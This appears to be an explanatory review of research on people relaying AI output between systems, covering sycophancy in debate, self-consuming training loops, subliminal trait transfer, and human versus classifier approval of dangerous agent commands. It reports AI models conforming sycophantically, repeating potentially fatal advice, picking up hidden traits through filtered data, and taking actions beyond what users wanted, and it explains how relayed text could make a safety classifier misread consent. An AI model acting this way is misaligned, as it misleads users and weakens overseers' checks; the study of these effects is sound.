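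This is a problem for people who condense the messages they relay. Unlike the offices March and Simon described, these models had worked out their own answers and could have defended them, but they mostly gave them up. When the developer shortened A's finding about 40 failed orders to "Discount codes break the checkout", they removed the evidence and probably made the claim more persuasive.

Models also responded to the quality of an argument. In a sample of 319 disagreements, another model scored both sides' reasoning out of 25. When the model changed its answer, the rival's reasoning scored 0.9 points higher on average, and when it kept its answer, its own reasoning scored 2.6 points higher.

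### Does the source matter, or the argument?

Models trust some sources more than the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) attributed the same false claim to the user, to a neutral third party, or to an apparently credible source such as an expert or a reference work. Models changed their answers far more often when the claim came from the credible source than when it was the user's belief. If B would give A's name more weight than the developer's, presenting A's finding as the developer's opinion could therefore make B trust it too little.

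In the same study, models received an answer either directly from a lookup tool or from a user who said the tool had returned it. Most models changed their own answers nearly as often for the user's report as for the tool's output. A developer can therefore restore much of a finding's weight by writing "A queried the order records and found this", but the sentence would work almost as well if A had never queried them.

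Labels have less influence when the model can read the argument. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), models saw a two-sentence rationale attributed to either an anonymous source or an expert, with every other word identical. The expert label made them 2.0 percentage points more likely to side with the source (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.3). *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) put authority labels on a growing number of other participants in a discussion. Models then moved about 28 points towards the answer those participants endorsed, whether it was right or wrong. The difference is probably partly because agreement among several labelled participants looks like independent confirmation, while a single label adds little to a reason the model can assess itself.

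This suggests that it matters more for a relay to keep A's reasons than to get A's name right. The name matters most when the reasons are missing, but a relay who shortens a message tends to leave out both.

### Debates without names

When AI agents exchange messages directly, each can usually distinguish its own text from another agent's. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured how much this distinction alone affects them. In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. When an agent disagreed with its peer, the researchers counted how often it switched to the peer's answer ("conformity") and how often it kept its own ("obstinacy").

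Their model of a debate represents an agent's belief as points spread over the possible answers. Reading an answer adds points to it, and the chance of giving an answer next time is its share of the total. If w_peer is the number of points the agent adds for its peer's answer and w_self the number it adds for its own,

conformity − obstinacy = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (w_peer − w_self)] / total points.

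Suppose an agent starts with 3 points on its own answer, 2 on its peer's and 1 on a third, and chooses each answer with probability proportional to its points. If it adds one point for each of the two answers it reads, it keeps its own with probability 4/8 (50%) and switches to its peer's with probability 3/8 (38%). If the peer's argument is the same but the agent adds four points instead of one because a peer gave the answer, the chance of switching rises to 6/11 (55%) and the chance of keeping its own falls to 4/11 (36%).

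To remove this effect, Choi and colleagues deleted the labels that marked answers as the agent's own or a peer's. They tested five open-weight models on four sets of questions. The labels had pushed agents towards their peers' answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and towards their own answers in the other two. The largest shift came from Qwen-32B on medical exam questions. Removing the labels cut the share of disagreements in which it switched to its peer's answer from 80% to 51%, and raised the share in which it kept its own from 19% to 49%. It also became 64% less likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one, but only 15% less likely to correct a wrong answer.

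Each agent debated a copy of itself, so it had no good reason to trust its peer more than itself. But Agents A and B come from different companies, and one may well be better at finding faults in a checkout. If so, deleting the names would remove useful information along with the bias. The debating models were also small by 2026 standards, with at most 32 billion parameters.

When a person pastes A's text into a chat with B, B's earlier answers keep the "assistant" label and A's text takes the user's. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) comes closer to this kind of mislabelling. It varied the author shown to a judging model independently of the true author, and found that the displayed label could bias scores in either direction. To get something like Choi's anonymous debate, the developer would have to open a new session, paste in both diagnoses without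 names, and ask which is better supported. Kim and Khashabi recommend much the same for correcting a model. In their experiment, a side-by-side comparison had the best balance of wrong answers corrected to right answers made wrong.

### Hunches that come back as findings

What a person adds when relaying a message can influence the receiver as much as the message itself. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult published medical cases, with or without a simulated clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. The prompt told the models to do their own analysis in both cases.

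When given an expert's list, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. The expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis, so some of this gain came from copying. When the list omitted the correct diagnosis and suggested poor next steps, accuracy fell by 5.4 points on average, but by 29.8 for GPT-4o and almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extended reasoning and 1.7 to 4.4 with it.

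Models that resisted a wrong diagnosis could still repeat bad advice. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the misleading next steps that raters had classed as potentially fatal. GPT-5 repeated 26% and Gemini 3 Pro 11%, each at its highest reasoning setting. Lopez and colleagues point out that such suggestions then look like the model's independent conclusions. In the checkout case, the developer might read in B's reply that the payment company is at fault and take this as confirmation of a guess that B had only picked up from the developer.

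Even a casual remark can change a model's recommendation. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* varied single details in written medical cases. According to Hua and colleagues' account of the results, when a borderline case mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the odds of a changed recommendation were 11.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most changes were towards less urgent care. The estimate is imprecise, but even the lower end of the interval is a large effect for a remark that contains no medical finding.

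Lopez and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt, and stating that the clinician was uncertain helped most. With that change, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of good ones. A developer who writes "my own hunch, unchecked" above the guess about the payment company gives B the same kind of signal.

### Cut and mislabelled at once

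No experiment appears to have had real people shorten one AI system's message and then tested how another system weighs the result. Kim and Khashabi came closest. They removed half the sentences from arguments written by one model and presented the rest to another model as the user's words.

Cutting these arguments made them less persuasive, but coming from the user made them more persuasive, and the two effects almost exactly cancelled. Models adopted an argument cut by half from the user 43% of the time and a complete argument in a side-by-side comparison 44% of the time. But the cut arguments improved the models' answers less. Per 100 disagreements, they fixed 26 answers and spoiled 17, a net gain of 9, compared with 12 for the side-by-side comparison. Someone who tracked only how often B agreed with A would miss this difference.

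The experiment probably understates the problem for a hidden relay. Its program cut sentences at random, marked the gaps with dots and added a notice to the model that parts were missing, whereas a person cuts what seems unimportant and doesn't mark the gaps. People in Bean's study often didn't know which symptoms mattered, so their omissions may do more damage than random ones, though omissions by someone who understands the subject may do less.

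A direct test would need four conditions. B would receive either A's complete report or a person's version of it, presented as either the user's words or A's. If B did badly with the person's version regardless of whose words it was presented as, better labels would not solve the problem, and people would need to pass on the original. If B did badly mainly when the text was presented as the user's, a line saying who wrote it might be enough.

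Such a test would need real people. Chang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o played the user, its results greatly overestimated how well people would do, because it did not make their mistakes. Training it on real conversations raised the correlation between its results and real users' from about 0.4 to about 0.64, which still leaves much of how people change a question unexplained.

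## Experiments in which human-chosen AI output trains the next model

In the relays described so far, B reads A's text in a conversation, and the text stops affecting B when the conversation ends. People also pass AI output on more slowly, by publishing or saving outputs they like, which a developer then collects to train a later model. Midjourney, an image generator, shows users four versions of a picture, and they ask for a larger copy of the one they prefer. A public dataset called JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from those users' choices as well as from Midjourney. Presumably few of the users thought they were sending a message to another AI.

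### From one choice to the next model

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out where this process leads when repeated. In each round, the current model produces K outputs, a person picks one, and a new model trains on many such picks.

Each output x has a reward r(x), a number for how much people like it. It is easier to work with w = e^r, which can be called the output's appeal. A person picks output k with probability

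w_k / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_K).

If one output has twice the appeal of another, people pick it two times in three when they see the two side by side. If the new model learns the picked outputs perfectly, then

new share of x = old share of x × K × (chance that a person picks x over K − 1 random outputs).

When people choose between two outputs, an output that wins exactly half of its comparisons keeps its share, and one that wins more often gains share. The best-of-n calculation covered a single such choice, but here each choice changes the next person's options.

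Ferbach and colleagues proved that average appeal rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × (variance of appeal) / (highest appeal).

The average keeps rising until the variance reaches zero. At that point the average is at its maximum, and the only outputs left are those tied for most appealing, in their original proportions relative to each other.

Suppose A writes equal numbers of three kinds of bug report. Confident reports state only a cause, balanced ones add some evidence, and cautious ones also list what A has not checked. People choose between two reports at a time, with odds proportional to the reports' appeal, which is 3, 2 and 1 respectively. A confident report wins 50% of the time against another confident one, 60% against a balanced one and 75% against a cautious one, or 61.7% on average. Confident reports therefore grow from 33.3% of the reports written to 41% of those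 chosen (33.3% × 2 × 0.617).

| Round | Confident | Balanced | Cautious | Average appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 41% | 35% | 24% | 2.17 |
| 2 | 49% | 35% | 16% | 2.33 |
| 3 | 56% | 33% | 10% | 2.46 |
| 5 | 69% | 27% | 4% | 2.65 |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% | 2.87 |

After ten rounds, A almost never mentions what it hasn't checked, so a developer who wanted to relay that information would usually have nothing to copy. This happens even though nobody in the example chose to remove cautious reports, and people preferred them to confident ones a quarter of the time.

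Showing people more options speeds this up. With a very large K, confident reports would reach 50% after one round and 75% after three. Ferbach and colleagues show that, in that limit, t rounds have the same effect as one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train a model towards outputs that people rate highly. RLHF penalizes the model for moving away from the original model, and here the penalty's weight is 1/t, so it weakens with every round.

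### Keeping some original data

If each new model also trains on a fixed set of original data, selection still has an effect, but the effect no longer builds up without limit. In the example, if two thirds of the training data always comes from the original equal mix and one third from people's latest choices, the shares settle at about 37% confident, 34% balanced and 29% cautious, with an average appeal of 2.08.

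Ferbach and colleagues proved that the model stays within a fixed distance of the original data if the selected share of the training data is below 1/K, where K is the number of options the selector chooses from. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extended the analysis to selectors who disagree with each other. It proved that, under the same condition, the loop settles at a single point and a small change in taste moves this point only slightly. Without original data, a tiny change in taste can decide which of two almost equally preferred outputs comes to dominate. With four options, as on Midjourney, the condition requires more than three quarters of the data to be original. A loop with less original data may still settle, but these proofs don't cover that case.

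Ferbach and colleagues also tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as planes and cats. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images, and a selection rule kept 2,500 for training the next version. An image classifier, rather than people, scored the images. When the score was the probability that an image showed a plane, the model was producing almost only planes within ten rounds.

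In a second test, the score was the classifier's confidence in the class it assigned to the image. This rule did not explicitly favour any class, but the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than others, and the class shares became increasingly unequal. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the shares stayed roughly equal and the average score still rose before levelling off.

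### Training on unselected output

A model trained on AI output can also lose variety when nobody selects that output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In early collapse, rare kinds of output disappear. In late collapse, the outputs vary little and barely resemble the original data.

Chance alone can cause this. If one output in 1,000 is of some rare kind and the next model trains on 1,000 outputs, there is a 37% chance that the training data contains none of that kind. A model that learns only from this data can't bring it back. Imperfect learning adds errors, which also build up from one generation to the next.

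Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, then trained a second copy on the first one's output, and so on. They gave each generation the same passage about medieval church towers to continue. The first generation wrote about church architecture, with some mistakes, but the ninth listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

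In Ferbach's model, training data is unlimited and learning is perfect, so outputs disappear only because people like them less, not by chance. A loop with real selectors and limited data would lose outputs for both reasons, and a cautious report that is both rare and unpopular would disappear quickly.

It is less clear how much unselected output a model can be trained on without harm. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of this research, includes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. It also cites a complaint that researchers use "model collapse" for several different failures, so results under that name may seem to conflict when they don't.

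### What a checker adds

A selector who knows something the model doesn't can also give the next model new information by rejecting bad outputs, much as the developer's knowledge of the shop could reach B by a second route. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a checker, either a person or a better model, that only accepts or rejects each output. They proved for a simple statistical model that this checking can prevent collapse, but that over many rounds the model converges on what the checker believes.

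Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the checker believes it is 11, and each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and 11. An estimate that starts at 14 moves to 12.5, then 11.75, and keeps improving as it approaches 11. An estimate that starts at 9.5 gets closer to the truth in the first round, at 10.25, but then moves further away, to 10.6 and 10.8. Early improvement is therefore weak evidence that more rounds will help.

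In one experiment, Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a checking program rated most realistic. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, its best score was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without checking, quality fell badly. But the strongest checker had been trained on all 60,000 images, so the generator was learning from them indirectly. With weaker checkers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

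In a test on news summaries, a small language model also improved over the first rounds when it retrained on the best eighth of its own summaries, but made no real progress when it retrained on all of them. The checker picked the best by comparing them with human-written summaries, so it had reference answers. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites other experiments in which checked AI output was better training data than unchecked output, and sometimes better than the full set of human-written data. Someone who saves the answers they like best, without checking them, is closer to Ferbach's selectors than to these checkers.

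### Whose taste, and whether it is genuine

If the model learns to produce what the selectors prefer, it matters who the selectors are. Ferbach and colleagues cite a warning in the documentation of Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, an image dataset, that the people who rated its images were mostly from Western, educated, rich countries. A scoring model trained on their ratings then helped select images for another, larger dataset.

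People's preferences can also drift towards whatever the model shows them, as in the loop studied in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Any type of output can then win permanently if it starts with a large enough advantage. In the bug-report example, confident reports would no longer be certain to win, because people who saw mostly cautious reports might come to prefer caution. If each round includes enough original data, the loop reaches the same outcome whatever the starting advantage.

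The model's owner usually selects too, by filtering the data before training. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the owner and the public both select in this way, no procedure can at once preserve variety, give both sides equal influence and make the outcome independent of the starting point.

Selectors may also be dishonest. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, considered a company that pays people to make bad choices on a rival's platform. The rival's model still moves towards what genuine users like if the paid selectors' tastes correlate positively with theirs. If the correlation is negative, that movement is not guaranteed, and adding real data is not a sufficient defence.

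If half of the people who choose between bug reports work for a rival and have exactly the opposite tastes to genuine users, confident and cautious reports win equally often against each other. Balanced reports, everyone's second choice, beat either kind 53% of the time, so they slowly take over. The average appeal to genuine users stays at 2.00 instead of rising towards 3.

Human selection of one model's training data can also affect another model. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) examines two models that train on each other's output. In a simulation with simple statistical models that depended strongly on each other, giving one model more human-selected data made the other a worse fit for its own users. The paper also gives a worked example in which extra selection harms the model it is meant to improve. This example is less convincing because, with the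 numbers used, repeated training would move the two models ever further from the stable point the paper analyses.

### Goblins in the training data

Most of these results come from theory or small simulations, and none of the experiments used real people as selectors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in widely used models, but the selector was again a program. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a scoring signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

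The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers without that personality, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the data for a later training stage of GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes a loop in which the score favours a quirk, the model produces more of it, and some of those outputs become training data. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

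OpenAI removed the scoring signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Filtering was possible because the habit showed up in visible words, but some traits can pass from one model to another without any such words.

### Traits that pass through a content filter

In 2025 Alex Cloud and co-authors reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A "teacher" model, instructed to love cats, continued lists of random numbers. A program kept only answers made up entirely of numbers in the right format. A "student" model then trained on those answers without seeing the instructions. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

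A person reading the lists would have found nothing about cats to remove. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that part of the preference can be encoded in how often each number occurs across thousands of lists, a pattern that a reader could not see in any single list.

Cloud and co-authors found the effect when teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when the two had started independently. They argued that training on the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, moves a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a related reason, that each model represents a trait partly in its own way, so text that passes the trait to one model passes it less reliably to another.

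Tang and colleagues tested this condition with Pythia, a family of small open models, some of which differ only in their random starting weights or the order of their training text. For each pairing, they counted how many students ended up preferring the teacher's animal more strongly than did any comparison student whose teacher had no such preference.

| Teacher and student share | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among those students |
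|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training text only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but a shared one makes it much stronger. The largest effects between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language, so ordinary training might produce smaller effects. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through filtered ordinary prose, which is closer than lists of numbers to what people publish.

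Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In one of their tests, training raised the share of a student's answers that mentioned wolves from 9% to 50%, but the share was only 13% when the student was tested without the system prompt used in training. They found no effect when training adjusted all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, and concluded that the add-on method caused the effect. That conclusion is too general, because Tang and colleagues found the effect in a different model with all weights adjusted.

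Testing the student for the teacher's trait may not be enough either. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students trained this way also shifted towards related traits. In 678 of 900 evaluations, some other trait increased more than the teacher's trait.

All these experiments concern training, which changes a model's weights, so they aren't evidence that B would pick up A's preferences by reading A's report in a conversation. They also mostly involve small models and harmless preferences for animals, trees or colours. Still, they show a limit to what people can achieve by reading AI output and keeping the parts that look harmless. Someone who collects training data would also need to know which model wrote the text and how its developers had trained it, but people who copy an AI's answer onto a web page rarely include that information.

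## Tests of whether a person in the middle catches dangerous or wrong output

Plenty of harmful AI output is obvious to anyone who looks, unlike a preference for cats hidden in lists of numbers. Researchers can plant such output, for example a command to delete a company's customer records, and count how many people stop it.

Most of the people in these tests approve output rather than relay it. Approvers and relays can both block output, so the results suggest how much protection the power to block gives.

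### One dangerous command each

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, previously asked users for permission before it ran commands. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for most individual subscribers and small teams. Their new sessions now start in "auto mode", in which a classifier model decides which actions to allow or block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared user approval with auto mode.

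A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The classifier judged the same commands.

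| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. The classifier caught 800 commands that testers missed, and testers caught 6 that the classifier missed. Anthropic reports these two counts and the total each caught, and the other figures follow by subtraction.

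If either the classifier or a tester could block a command, together they would stop 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. That is six more than the classifier would stop alone. Based on the testers' overall catch rate, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands that got past the classifier tended to get past people too.

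If testers could overrule the classifier and judged each command exactly as they did in the study, only the 137 dangerous commands that both blocked would be stopped, or 13%. People would presumably look harder at a command that a classifier had just flagged, so the true figure would be higher. The share of dangerous commands stopped could therefore range from 13% to 90%, depending on whose approval is final.

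Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who approve everything without reading also get through prompts faster, so they may be over-represented among those who had already seen 50. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous command appeared, which would help rule this out.

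### What the testers had at stake

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when users let it run for longer. It advertises that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). This commercial interest is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the experiment, but it doesn't make Anthropic's count of 143 wrong.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had no customers to lose, so they may have read less carefully than a developer who would have to explain a deleted database to an employer. But they also knew that someone was watching, which should have made them more careful than usual.

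Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026, in which users did have something to lose. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Both percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't apply to ordinary ones.

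The experiment measures how people typically treat permission prompts, not how well a careful person could do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a separate test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than employees wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. Some of the 52 were collected because an employee had refused them. The article calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

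The classifier also looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It doesn't examine edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and undo those later. If B lengthened the checkout's wait by editing a project file, the classifier would never assess that edit, even though it would cause customers to be charged twice, but a developer who remembered fact 10 could stop it.

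Relaying can even weaken the classifier. Anthropic shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so that the agent's explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. The classifier uses the user's messages to determine what the user has authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. When a developer pastes A's report into B's session as plain text, A's suggestions become part of the user's messages, so "restart the payment server" could count as the developer's consent.

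Anthropic faces a similar problem when one Claude agent delegates a task to another, because the second agent receives the task as a user message. The classifier therefore checks the task before the handover, while it is still identifiable as an agent's choice. A developer who carries text between two companies' products bypasses that check.

### Single actions and whole plans

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have also either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

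But when Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than single requests. That is plausible, because plans are mostly in ordinary language and arrive before any work has been done, and users see far fewer plans than commands.

A plan also gives people more to disagree with. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual choices, whether they come one at a time or as part of a plan, and rejects any plan that contains a choice they object to. The user would accept a plan with 16 choices 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). This matches the real figures exactly, even though the user examines choices no more closely when they are part of a plan.

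Many rejections may also have nothing to do with harm. For example, someone may reject a plan because they want a blue button instead of a green one. A rejection rate mixes caught errors with false blocks and matters of taste, so neither the 3% nor the 39% measures how often people catch errors. Planting a dangerous step in some plans, as the vendor did with single commands, would show whether people review plans better than single commands.

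Plans may still be a better place for a relay to step in than prompts for individual edits, even if people read plans no more carefully. Unlike a prompt to edit line 212 of a settings file, B's plan for the checkout would probably give the reason for the longer wait, which could remind the developer that A had already tried a longer wait.

### How much harm still gets through

The catch rate alone doesn't determine how safe the approved items are. Let q be the base rate, the share of items that are harmful before anyone checks them. Let h be the catch rate and f the false-block rate, the share of harmless items that the checker stops. Harmful items that pass make up q(1−h) of the total, and harmless items that pass make up (1−q)(1−f). The harmful share of what passes is therefore

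q(1−h) / [q(1−h) + (1−q)(1−f)].

Anthropic measured an f of 0.4% for the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It does not report how often the testers blocked harmless commands, but the 3% of requests that users reject in practice can stand in for that rate if we assume nearly all requests are harmless.

If one command in a hundred is dangerous, 10,000 commands include 100 dangerous ones and 9,900 harmless ones. A person with the testers' catch rate lets through 86 dangerous commands and 9,603 harmless ones, so 0.89% of approved commands are dangerous. The classifier lets through 11 dangerous commands and 9,860 harmless ones, so 0.11% of approved commands are dangerous.

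| Checker | h | f | Harmful share passed, q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0.10% | 1.0% | 10% |
| Person | 13.6% | 3% | 0.089% | 0.89% | 9.0% |
| Person after 50 prompts | 5% | 3% | 0.098% | 0.98% | 9.8% |
| Classifier | 89% | 0.4% | 0.011% | 0.11% | 1.2% |
| Classifier and person, either can block | 89.6% | 3.4% | 0.011% | 0.11% | 1.2% |

After answering 50 prompts, a person blocks harmful and harmless items at nearly the same rate (h is close to f), so their checking barely changes the harmful share of what gets through.

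Adding a person to the classifier doesn't change the rounded figures either. Per 10,000 commands, the person would stop about 0.6 additional dangerous ones and nearly 300 additional harmless ones, or roughly 500 false blocks for each extra catch. This estimate is pessimistic because some of the requests that real users reject are harmless but not what they wanted. The formula also treats all harmful items alike, though one extra catch could be worth 500 interruptions if it saved a customer database.

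When q is small, the harmful share that passes is nearly proportional to q, so preventing harmful proposals can help more than trying to catch them. Suppose that leaving out fact 10 raised the chance of a harmful proposal from B from 1% to 10%. A developer who read the permission prompts and had the testers' catch rate would lower that only to 9%, while passing on the fact would have kept it at 1%.

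### A reviewer between research agents

Reviewers can do better when they judge a substantial piece of work and have time to read it. In *Agent Laboratory*, Schmidgall, Su and colleagues (2025) built a chain of agents that turns a person's research idea into a machine-learning paper. Agents with roles such as "PhD student", "postdoc" and "engineer" review the literature, plan an experiment, prepare the data, run the experiment, interpret the results and write the report.

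In autonomous mode, each stage's output goes straight to the next. In "co-pilot" mode, a researcher reads it first and either lets it through or has the agents repeat the stage with the researcher's notes. The researcher sits between one agent's output and the next agent's input, as in a full relay, but can't rewrite the output. Being able to block output gives the researcher more power than the comment-only reviewers had in the story-writing chains, where they barely affected how varied the stories were.

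Outside researchers gave the co-pilot papers an average of 4.38 out of 10, compared with 3.8 for the autonomous papers. Accepted papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, averaged 5.85, so human review closed just over a quarter of the gap between the autonomous papers and accepted ones.

For the more detailed scores, Schmidgall and colleagues compare the co-pilot papers with an average for autonomous papers from three models. Nearly every co-pilot stage used only one of those models, OpenAI's o1-mini, so the table uses o1-mini's autonomous papers for the comparison.

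| Score out of 4 | Autonomous, o1-mini | Co-pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1.7 | 2.38 |
| Clarity | 2.1 | 2.63 |
| Presentation | 2.4 | 2.88 |
| Quality | 2.3 | 2.75 |
| Significance | 2.2 | 2.25 |
| Contribution | 2.2 | 2.13 |

The reviewers seem to have made the papers sounder and easier to read without making the findings more important. Some said they struggled to get the agents to do exactly what they wanted, which is unsurprising because the reviewers could send work back but not change it.

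The study is too small to support firm conclusions. The co-pilot averages for each group of topics are all multiples of 0.25, which would fit four researchers with two papers each. Each researcher also chose one of their two topics freely, while the autonomous papers all answered set questions. The models date from 2024, and current agents might produce fewer of the flaws that the reviewers fixed.

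An automated reviewer also gave the autonomous papers an average score of 6.1, above the level of an accepted NeurIPS paper and far above the 3.8 that people gave them. Letting such a program decide which work was good enough would have let weak papers through. Anthropic's classifier did much better than people because it is usually easier to tell whether a command would destroy something than whether an experiment is worth publishing.

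### When two are worse than one

A review of 106 experiments offers a way to reconcile these seemingly conflicting studies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measures differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that it can combine experiments that used different scoring.

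People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is demanding because people may not know beforehand which would do better, but it is the right one for deciding whether a person adds anything to an AI system that could work by itself.

The average combines gains and losses. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment in the review found both patterns across tasks with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%).

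| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves or the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person had the final say, so someone bad at the task could overrule good advice. Spotting dangerous commands after 50 prompts resembles the hotel review task. Knowing that release 4.2 changed how discounts work is more like the bird recognition task, because the developer knows the shop better than either agent does.

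The same pattern appears in newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code the studies for an update covering generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on less data, because only 171 of the comparisons included the AI's performance alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and errors by the agents could have affected the results.

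Combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work than when both did the same task. This is only a correlation, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But the distinction applies well to a relay, since a developer who comments on agent A's report is dividing the work, while one who rewrites it is redoing A's part.

Combining separate judgements can also help when their errors differ. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because doctors and models made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. In that study, each person and model gave a diagnosis, and the researchers combined them. An approver who reads a finished proposal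 may not form an independent opinion. Anthropic's testers added very little to the classifier, catching only 6 of the 116 commands it missed.

### More output than anyone can read

Reviewers can only catch errors in text they read, and agents now produce too much for them to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied the company's staff and concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives their estimates of how long a person would need to read a week's output from their agents at 250 words a minute.

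| Staff | Hours of reading | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

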